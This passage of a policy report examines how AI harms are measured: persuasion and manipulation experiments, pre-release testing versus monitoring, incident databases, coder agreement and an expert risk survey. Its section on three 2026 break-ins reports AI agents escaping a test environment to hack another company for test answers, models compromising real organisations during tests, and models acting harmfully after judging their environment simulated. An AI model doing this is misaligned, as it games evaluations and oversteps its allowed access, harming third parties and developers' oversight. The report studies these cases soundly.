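The British experiments are hard to classify under this definition. The models were most persuasive when they filled their arguments with information, which looks like rational persuasion. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so a participant who reasoned about the evidence could still have been persuaded by a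 false statistic.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation itself. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro after it had been given a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to it when it had the same kind of goal but, instead of those instructions, was told not to deceive. A control group turned over cards with one-sided information. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion again and faced two choices, one involving money, that tested whether they would act on it.

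The control group in this design also saw one-sided information, so the comparison comes closer to measuring uplift than one with people who saw nothing. Using two versions of the model also separates its tendency to manipulate from how successful its attempts are.

The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and between countries, so a developer can't assume that results from British voters apply to Indian investors. Most importantly for testers, the frequency of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well the model changed people's minds, so counting them in transcripts, though easy, can't replace an experiment with people.

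### From a shift in opinion to large-scale harm

A model that shifts opinion by ten points in an experiment would shift a country's opinion by less, because participants agree to talk to the model and are paid for it, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign gets 2% of voters to have such a conversation and that 40% of the effect lasts. The average shift across the electorate is 0.02 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. If 60% of voters instead used an everyday assistant that leaned the same way and was equally persuasive, the average shift would be 2.4 points, which is 30 times as large because the assistant reaches 30 times as many voters.

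A 2.4-point shift in agreement doesn't mean a 2.4% shift in the vote, because someone who moves from 30 to 40 on a question about taxes may vote exactly as before. Opponents can also use the same models, and some of their arguments may cancel each other out. But people may talk to an assistant every day instead of once, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of many conversations add up.

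Experiments also can't include the harm that matters most. Akbulut and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to cause participants real harm, so they measure small changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy. But the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. However large the sample, someone still has to judge whether the small changes indicate significant harm.

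The gap is even wider for high-stakes decision-makers, whom the EU's Code includes in its definition. A model that misled one defence minister during a crisis could do more damage than one that slightly shifted a million people's opinions. Volunteers recruited online are a poor substitute for ministers, who have advisers but less time to check what they read.

### Before or after release

OpenAI prefers to handle many manipulation risks by monitoring after release, whereas Google and the EU want an assessment first. Google checks new frontier models against its thresholds before their first full external release. Its manipulation threshold describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result.

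There is a good case for OpenAI's view, because reach matters a great deal, as the example of the two campaigns shows, and a developer learns about reach only when people use the model. Google's framework also offers some support for waiting. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation threshold, partly because this kind of harm develops slowly and society can defend itself. If so, a developer should often have time to notice a campaign and shut it down.

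However, monitoring can detect some harms too late to prevent them. Discovering a manipulation campaign two weeks after an election, for example, doesn't protect the vote. Monitoring also reveals attempts more readily than effects. A developer can see how many accounts are spreading a story, but not whether readers believe it, and the finding of Akbulut and colleagues suggests that counting the manipulative techniques in the text won't show this either. An experiment before release can measure the effect directly.

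Monitoring also requires that the developer can see how people use the model. It can't when anyone can download the weights and run them privately, as with the Llama model that a second model made half as persuasive again. For such a release, a test beforehand may be the developer's only chance to change its mind. (It would not stop a propagandist who already had an equally persuasive model, so the test should compare the new model with those.)

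Tests before release have their own weaknesses. Google's threshold doesn't define "substantially", so it is unclear whether a shift of 11.8 points would count. Experiments with people are slow and may need repeating for each country and subject. Simulated conversations are quicker. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 of them with ten models for *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, and used a language model to judge how each model treated its simulated user. The judge's verdicts matched the experts' majority rating in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The ten models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding harmful behaviour but by only 15.9 in being helpful, so a buyer who compared only helpfulness would miss most of the difference. But a simulated user has no real beliefs to change, so this method measures a model's effect on people only indirectly.

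On balance, Google and the EU are right to require an assessment before release, and OpenAI is right that this assessment can't be the only one. The formula for added harm uses both experiments, which help estimate how much a model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and monitoring, which shows how many people are trying. OpenAI could therefore run persuasion experiments and still hold that monitoring matters more.

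Developers should also repeat the experiments when they update a model, but Google's current rules don't guarantee this. Google requires a new assessment of a later version only if the model has gained meaningful capabilities or improved materially, and the gain could undermine the earlier case for its safety. To check for such gains, Google looks at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may add quick versions of its more specific tests. The two versions of GPT-4o in the British experiments were about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. A developer that relied on size and general scores could release a similar update without noticing that it was more persuasive.

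## What recorded incidents show

Records of AI incidents sometimes reveal harms that nobody thought to look for, which tests rarely do because testers choose their tasks in advance. Several organisations collect these records, mostly from the news, and researchers have coded many of the incidents by both cause and type of harm.

### How the databases work

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers to submit news reports. Editors check the reports and group those about the same event into a single incident. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the editors' definition of an incident, which covers any alleged "harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so a crash that a driver barely avoided can count.

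The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from this database and uses a language model to classify them in two steps, which *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes. The model first summarises the reports, lists the harms, and assigns a cause and a risk domain. It then rates the severity of the harms in ten categories, such as financial loss and physical harm. For the second step it receives only the list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had caused errors in its severity ratings.

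The OECD's monitor finds events through a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards (where harm is still only possible) and unrelated news. The monitor can count a long-running scandal more than once, because articles that appear more than four days after an event may be entered as a separate event.

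| Collection | Who finds the events | Who codes them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers and editors | Several optional schemes | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |
| MIT tracker | Uses the AI Incident Database | A language model | 1,600 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Language models | About 16,133 incidents and hazards (June 2026) |
| *RiskNet* | Software that scans news, mostly in English and Chinese | A language model trained on labels that experts had checked | 54,386 incidents |

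The first figure comes from *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the second from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and the third from the OECD.

The largest collection, *RiskNet*, is more than 30 times the size of the smallest, partly because its creators searched hundreds of millions of articles. Its size also depends on how software decides that two reports describe the same event. When a report could join a group by matching just one of its members, more than 260,000 reports ended up in a single "incident". The creators then required each report to match every other report in its group, but this splits some incidents into several. In a test with 351 known incidents, the software found 476. If it overcounts at the same rate on the full dataset, the true number of incidents is closer to 40,000.

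The World Internet Conference reports that the OECD monitor recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about 6,900, or 50% more than in 2025. Harm may not be growing that fast. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been recoding older events since, so some of the increase between 2024 and 2025 may come from the new method. The totals also include hazards, such as a June 2026 entry about Finland's plan to use AI throughout its public sector, which raised fears about jobs. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

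### Causes and types of harm

The AI Incident Database publishes automatically generated MIT codes for 988 of its incidents. These codes differ considerably from those the MIT team gave to risks in the literature.

| | Recorded incidents | Risks in the MIT repository |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI / human / other | 71% / 28% / 1% | 42% / 38% / 21% |
| Intent: intentional / unintentional / other | 42% / 57% / 1% | 35% / 35% / 30% |
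| Timing: before / after deployment / other | 2% / 97% / 1% | 13% / 62% / 25% |

The "Other" category almost disappears among recorded incidents, perhaps because a news story usually names who or what caused the harm, while a paper about "economic disruption" may not. Few recorded incidents happen before deployment, as one would expect, since most records start with a news report and few journalists see a company's internal tests.

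According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents caused by humans and the share caused intentionally both rose every year from 2021 to 2025. About half of all incidents in the tracker now count as intentional.

The 988 incidents fall into these domains:

| Risk domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
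| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |
| The other two domains together | 40 | 4% |

Of the 261 incidents in the second row, 253 belong to the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". In these incidents, a system did its job badly, like the chatbot that gave the wrong dose of a medicine. About a quarter of the recorded incidents therefore came from too little ability, which capability lists aren't designed to catch.

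This share has been shrinking, however, while misuse has been growing. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors were behind 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025.

### The share under the EU's four risks

The AI Incident Database doesn't sort incidents by the four risks that the EU's Code specifies, but the closest MIT subdomains give a rough estimate of how many incidents those risks would cover. The database lists the size of only the five largest subdomains, so some numbers come from subtraction.

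| Risk in the EU Code | Closest MIT category | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN and cyber offence | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 283 − 193 (fraud) − 84 (disinformation) = 6 |
| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Up to 84 |
| Loss of control | System safety, except lack of capability | Up to 261 − 253 = 8 |
| Total | | Up to 98 of 988, or 10% |

The true share is probably lower. The 84 incidents include surveillance, which isn't manipulation, and the 8 may include systems that were merely hard to understand. If none of those 92 incidents qualified, 6 would remain, or 0.6%. The share could also be higher, because the fraud category includes "targeted manipulation", and some of its targets may have been high-stakes decision-makers.

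The earlier version of the MIT tracker gives a similar result. It had 426 incidents involving malicious actors, of which 329 were fraud or targeted manipulation. The other 97 were about 8% of all incidents in the tracker at the time.

In *RiskNet*, by contrast, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm alone make up 18% of incidents, about 30 times their share in the AI Incident Database. The two collections use different news sources, and *RiskNet* can assign one incident to several domains. Its software also makes many mistakes choosing among subdomains. So "at most a tenth" fairly describes what volunteers have submitted to one database, but not AI harm in general.

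### Harms that capability lists mostly miss

Fraud is the largest group of intentional harms in the MIT tracker. Since April 2025, for example, the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns that use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials. According to the World Internet Conference, the senders build trust and then try to get access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Cloning a voice doesn't require a frontier model, and a single fraud causes far less damage than OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer could therefore pass every test in its safety framework and still sell a tool well suited to this crime.

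Sexual deepfakes are fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual situations. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that an update to xAI's Grok in December 2025 let users sexualise images of real women and minors. By one estimate, Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, and the British media regulator opened an investigation. xAI then limited the image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. These measures changed Grok's affordances, meaning who could use it and for what. Most people want an image model to have the underlying skill of editing photographs.

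The case also shows that the number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have produced about 160,000 in a day, but a database might record all of them as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsettled question whether one model harming many people should count as one incident or many.

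Chatbots can also harm vulnerable people who confide in them. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in Florida. She alleged that one of them had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to it over months of conversation. A model can do this kind of harm without any dangerous capability, by being engaging, available at any hour and bad at recognising a crisis. Booth notes that incidents in the MIT domain that covers such relationships rose in 2025, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell.

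A provider could identify any of these three harms as systemic under the EU's Code, but no company has to set a capability threshold for them, and it is hard to see what that threshold would be. The MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. For most of these incidents, it would be more useful to know who can use the system and what it refuses to do than how capable it is.

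### How often coders agree

All these shares depend on somebody, or some software, choosing the right code. A common check is to have two people code the same incidents separately and compare their answers. Simple percentages can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

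It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether a person or an AI system caused each of 100 incidents, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: AI | Coder B: human |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: AI | 60 | 10 |
| Coder A: human | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 incidents, or 0.80. Each chose "AI" 70% of the time, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of cases and both choose "human" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Researchers usually call this "moderate" agreement.

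The correction for chance matters most when nearly every incident has the same code, as with timing. Suppose two coders each mark 97 of 100 incidents as "after deployment" and 3 as "before", but pick different sets of 3. They agree on 94% of incidents, but chance alone would produce about 94.2% agreement (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03), so kappa is slightly below zero. The software behind *RiskNet* assigned the right timing in 94% of test cases, but labeling every case "after deployment" might have done about as well.

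Agreement between people classifying the same incidents varies widely. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers coded ten incidents. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical, was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. The two experts who labelled each incident in a *RiskNet* sample agreed more, with a kappa of 0.74, but they were reviewing labels proposed by a language model, which may have led both towards the same answer.

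People may find it easier to agree on harms than on causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children and checked its coding on a sample of 150. It calls agreement "acceptable" for the type of harm and only "moderate" for how the system failed. This makes sense, because a reporter can usually find out what happened to a child but seldom learns what went wrong inside the software.

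Language models are at least as reliable as people at some of this work. In the MIT pilot, several models matched the reviewers' agreed answers on severity, domain and cause at least as well as the two reviewers matched each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications after the team clarified the instructions, but the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compares a language model's labels with those of two annotators for how organisations responded to 300 incidents. The model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other.

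A small error rate can badly distort the count of a rare category. The estimate above counted only 6 incidents of cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm among 988. If the software wrongly put just 1% of the other 982 in that category, it would add about ten false cases to the real ones. The same error rate would distort the count of a large category, such as fraud, much less.

### Three break-ins with different causes

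Three cases from 2026 show what each way of sorting adds. All three involve hacking, so sorting by capability would group them together.

In July, a group of OpenAI models left their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of AI agents designing and carrying out such an attack on their own. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) the incident was "unprecedented". Some safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, weeks before OpenAI came to that conclusion about Astra.

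After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. It found that three of its models had broken into real systems at three organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises that were supposed to be isolated, but the environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

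The third case had human attackers. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The attackers hijacked an AI tool during months of preparation, according to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the hijacking of Binance's own tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

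| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability domain | Hacking | Hacking | Hacking, mostly by people |
| Entity | AI | AI, after a human mistake | Human |
| Intended by the people in charge of the system? | No | No | No, but the attackers intended it |
| Timing | During tests | During tests | After deployment |
| Harm domain | Another company's security | Three organisations' security | Money |
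| Main remedy | Change what the models tend to do, and monitor tests | Check that the test environment is isolated | Limit what the company's own tool may do |

The capability column would have been useful to OpenAI before July, since a developer that knows its models can hack has a reason to watch them closely. It would have helped Binance much less, because a tool with modest skills can help a thief if it has access to the right systems, and a test of its hacking ability might have shown nothing worrying. Binance needed to know what permissions the tool had and who could give it instructions.

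The causes point more directly to the remedies, though the Anthropic case again has two causes. Isolating the environment would have kept the models from reaching anyone, and the open connection would have done no harm if the models had stopped when they reached a real organisation's systems. Anthropic later put two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of one of the incidents. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates the company found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so it is uncertain how they would behave if they thought the systems were real. Until that is clearer, isolating the environment looks like the more dependable remedy.

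The MIT taxonomy would probably put the three cases in different domains. OpenAI's models pursued a goal that conflicted with their developer's wishes, which has its own subdomain under system safety. The Binance theft could go under attacks on AI systems, in the privacy and security domain, or under fraud. Either way, the estimate of the share covered by the EU's four risks would leave it out. The databases also make it hard to find similar cases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of these databases and finds that none fully requires coders to record how an AI agent went wrong.

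### The European response

Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the first two cases as soon as that month. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Fines under the AI Act can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

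Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The timing of a harm could therefore decide whether the law applies, even though timing seems to be the least informative of the MIT codes because 97% of recorded incidents have the same one. There is a strong argument for applying the Act, because the exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but these tests reached the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

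California's law raises a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues describe what it requires developers to report as a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, but none of the three cases is known to have injured anyone. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether a break-in during a hacking test meets those conditions.

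### What the records leave out

The records consist largely of incidents that journalists chose to cover. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed. Reporters also tend to describe what they can see, so they name Meta when a scam spreads on Facebook, but often nobody knows which tool the scammer used. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, and nobody classifying those incidents could tell which model's capabilities mattered.

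Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of the total, while others have declined or come and gone. Reports of discrimination fell in 2025, which could mean that hiring tools had improved or, just as easily, that editors had moved on to deepfakes.

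The counts also do not show how risky a system is to use, because nobody knows how often people use it without harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analyses 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database and notes that no regulator counts such incidents per unit of use. As a substitute, it uses the number of stars that programmers have given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars may indicate how popular the tools are, but they do not measure how many videos people make with them.

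Some incidents stay hidden until somebody looks for them. Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also note that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses, which are a standard source of warnings in other high-risk industries. If Anthropic's models had stopped short of entering a real system, the open connection would have been just as dangerous, but outsiders might never have heard of it.

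The most serious gap in these databases is harms that have not happened yet. If large AI-assisted biological attacks occurred at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be e^(−10r). That chance is still 5% when r is 0.3, so ten years without an attack would be compatible with almost one every three years. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but most of the years in these databases came before any model could have helped much with such an attack. The absence of one is therefore weak evidence about the models of 2026.

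## What expert surveys add

Experts can estimate the likelihood of disasters that haven't happened yet, which incident databases can't record. Earlier surveys mostly asked about AI as a whole, but in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 separate risks, taken from the subdomains of the MIT repository.

### How the survey worked

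The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets participants correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most famous participant. The survey had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Just over two-thirds worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

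Each expert assessed only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

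The scale covered ten areas of harm. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy, or a "total surveillance state". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these may not be equally bad. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, so a risk that mainly costs money may reach the top level too easily.

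### Risks that stayed above 10%

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
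| Centralised power | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order means little, but the estimates are high. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, points out that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as "intolerable".

The experts thought pragmatic mitigations would make every risk less severe. The chance of a catastrophe from competition fell to 7%, for example. Five risks stayed above 10%:

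| Risk | Chance with mitigations | Experts who claimed expertise | On a typical capability list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 120 | Yes |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 | Yes |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 | No |
| Centralised power | 11% | 80 | No |

Capability lists therefore cover two of the five risks, the two with the highest chance of catastrophe under business as usual. This supports the companies' decision to watch for weapons and hacking. However, as Saeri and colleagues concede, the two categories overlap. If they are largely the same risk, capability lists cover one risk out of four.

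The other three depend on much more than what a model can do. Environmental harm comes largely from the energy that data centres use, so a less capable model with a billion users could do more damage than a more capable one with a thousand. Unemployment depends partly on capability and partly on how many firms replace their staff. Power becomes centralised when a few companies or governments own the best systems. As with gradual disempowerment, tests of autonomous work could give only a vague warning of unemployment or centralised power.

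The number five is not very meaningful, because the researchers chose the 10% cut-off only as a convenient reference level. Misalignment, the category closest to loss of control, fell to 9%. An 8% cut-off would have included it and made capability lists look somewhat better.

The experts' ranking is also very different from the incident records. In one incident database, cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up less than 1% of entries. The findings are compatible because the database counts past events of every size, while the experts estimated the chance of extreme ones.

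Saeri and colleagues produced a second ranking by asking all the experts, whatever their field, to choose up to three risks that concerned them most. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% of the experts would have chosen each risk.

| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralised power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
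| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Nearly three-quarters of the experts left even the most popular choice off their lists. The third most popular choice is close to what the EU's Code calls harmful manipulation. Most company frameworks leave this risk out, but many experts apparently take it seriously. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth here but twentieth by severity. The severity scale may have missed something that worries experts about such dependence, or people may worry more about risks outside their own field.

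### Who is responsible and who is vulnerable

The experts also rated seven groups, ranging from developers of general-purpose models to members of the public. For each risk, they rated how responsible each group was for addressing it and how vulnerable the group was, on scales from 1 to 5. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers' responsibility was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings. Members of the public usually got 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Among industries, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

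A list of capabilities doesn't show who is responsible for a harm. Saeri and colleagues define responsibility by a group's "causal influence" (how far it causes or contributes to the harm), its obligation to act, and its skills and resources. We may know that a model can hack without knowing whether to blame a developer who released it without safeguards, a company that connected it to the payroll system, or the thief who gave it instructions.

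Vulnerability also depends on how the harm reaches people. One expert said that a bank using a biased lending model is highly vulnerable, but the person denied a loan is extremely vulnerable. That person may never have used the model, so a developer who looked only at its users would miss the people denied loans.

The survey would have benefited from more information about causes. None of its seven groups consists of criminals. "AI users" includes anyone who uses a system without significantly modifying it, so a fraudster and an office worker are in the same group. One expert called users "minimally responsible" for weapons and cyberattacks because they don't control how systems are designed or repaired, but that description doesn't fit a user who carries out an attack. Another expert complained that colleagues were treating users as innocent victims of toxic content, even though users often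 request it. Separate ratings for people who intend harm and people who don't would have avoided this confusion.

Experts also disagreed about what responsibility means. Some thought governments were most responsible because they can make rules for everyone. One replied that this was like holding judges responsible for crimes. The researchers asked for a single rating that combined who could act, who should act and who had caused the problem, so the ratings can't settle this dispute. They are better evidence of whom experts expect to act than of whom a court should hold liable.

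### What people forget when a list is short

The list of risks people are given can affect their answers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment, first published in 1978, in which college students saw a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

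Other students saw a shorter tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, such as vandalism. These problems belonged under "all other problems" instead. Students with the full tree had attributed 19.5%, 14.4% and 5.1% of failures to the three missing branches, and 7.8% to other problems. If students with the shorter tree had accounted for the missing branches, they should have put about 46.8% of failures under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there.

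A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers also repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
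| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People raised their estimates for other problems, but by far too little. The mechanics did better than the students but still accounted for only about half of what they should have. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the short one, so their exact figures are uncertain. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

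People gave the missing percentage points to the branches they could see. Among the students, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the tree left out the first three branches. In another experiment, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

Short lists of AI risks could mislead people in two ways. A company that lists only weapons, hacking and AI research might spend too much of its safety budget on these and too little on other risks. Its managers might also underestimate the total danger. The EU's Code requires providers to look for risks beyond its four specified ones, which should help. But a provider that starts with those four may still underestimate what is missing, much like a mechanic with a short fault tree. It would do better to draw up its own list before looking at the official one, and to have people outside the company do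 the same.

A longer list isn't automatically more accurate, because the way it divides the risks matters too. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), also found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Most company frameworks separate weapons from hacking, whereas the MIT taxonomy puts them together. MIT also has separate categories for centralised power and inequality, which a company might combine as "economic effects" if it listed them at all. Splitting or combining risks in these ways could affect how seriously people take them.

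The problem in the car experiment is more likely to affect the MIT survey's question about top concerns than its severity ratings. The students' estimates had to add up to 100, so anything they took from one branch had to go to another. Similarly, each top concern an expert chose used up one of three places. Saeri and colleagues had experts rate the severity of each risk separately, so a high rating for weapons didn't require a low one for unemployment. The list also had no entry for "other", so experts had nowhere to record a risk that the MIT repository had missed.

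### How far to trust the probabilities

The people who answered the survey may be more worried than experts in general. Some nominated themselves, and only 20% of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed it. People who have spent years studying a danger may also overestimate it. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. This matters particularly for environmental harm, because that figure comes from only 34 people, all of whom had named it as a field of expertise. But forecasters may know too little about 24 technical subjects to tell them apart.

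Some categories were vague enough for experts to interpret them differently. One expert asked whether to count all the harm from AI that works worse for some groups, or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. Biology tests that lack a baseline have the same problem. Another expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as unsafe releases. Those harms have their own categories, so a single disaster could be counted several times.

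Experts also seem to have understood the financial threshold differently. In several comments, experts set the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, apparently because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. On that reading, ordinary online fraud could already count as a catastrophe. California's law, by contrast, counts only the damage from a single incident. The "pragmatic mitigations" were also vague, so an expert who imagined strict international rules may have expected a much larger improvement than one who imagined a few voluntary audits.

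Averages can hide such differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and ten put it at 45%. The average is 5.4%, although none of the experts gave an estimate close to that. A minority of high estimates may help explain why all 24 risks, including toxic content, stayed above 5% even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

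The researchers didn't ask for the chance that at least one of the 18 risks that reached 10% would occur, and they warn against inferring it. The risks are not independent, and the combined chance depends on how much they overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the same few disasters account for most of the estimates, the combined chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

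Nobody has good historical data to check these numbers against. Saeri and colleagues describe them as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard a 20% estimate could agree with a 2% one. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The survey is therefore more useful for deciding which risks deserve attention than for deciding whether a particular risk is tolerable.

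Waiting until 2030 won't show whether an expert's estimate was accurate either. If environmental harm from AI has caused no catastrophe by then, that won't prove a 12% estimate wrong, because it already implied that a catastrophe was unlikely. The EU's Code requires forecasts of when a model will reach the next capability tier. These should be easier to check, because developers can compare each date with later test results.
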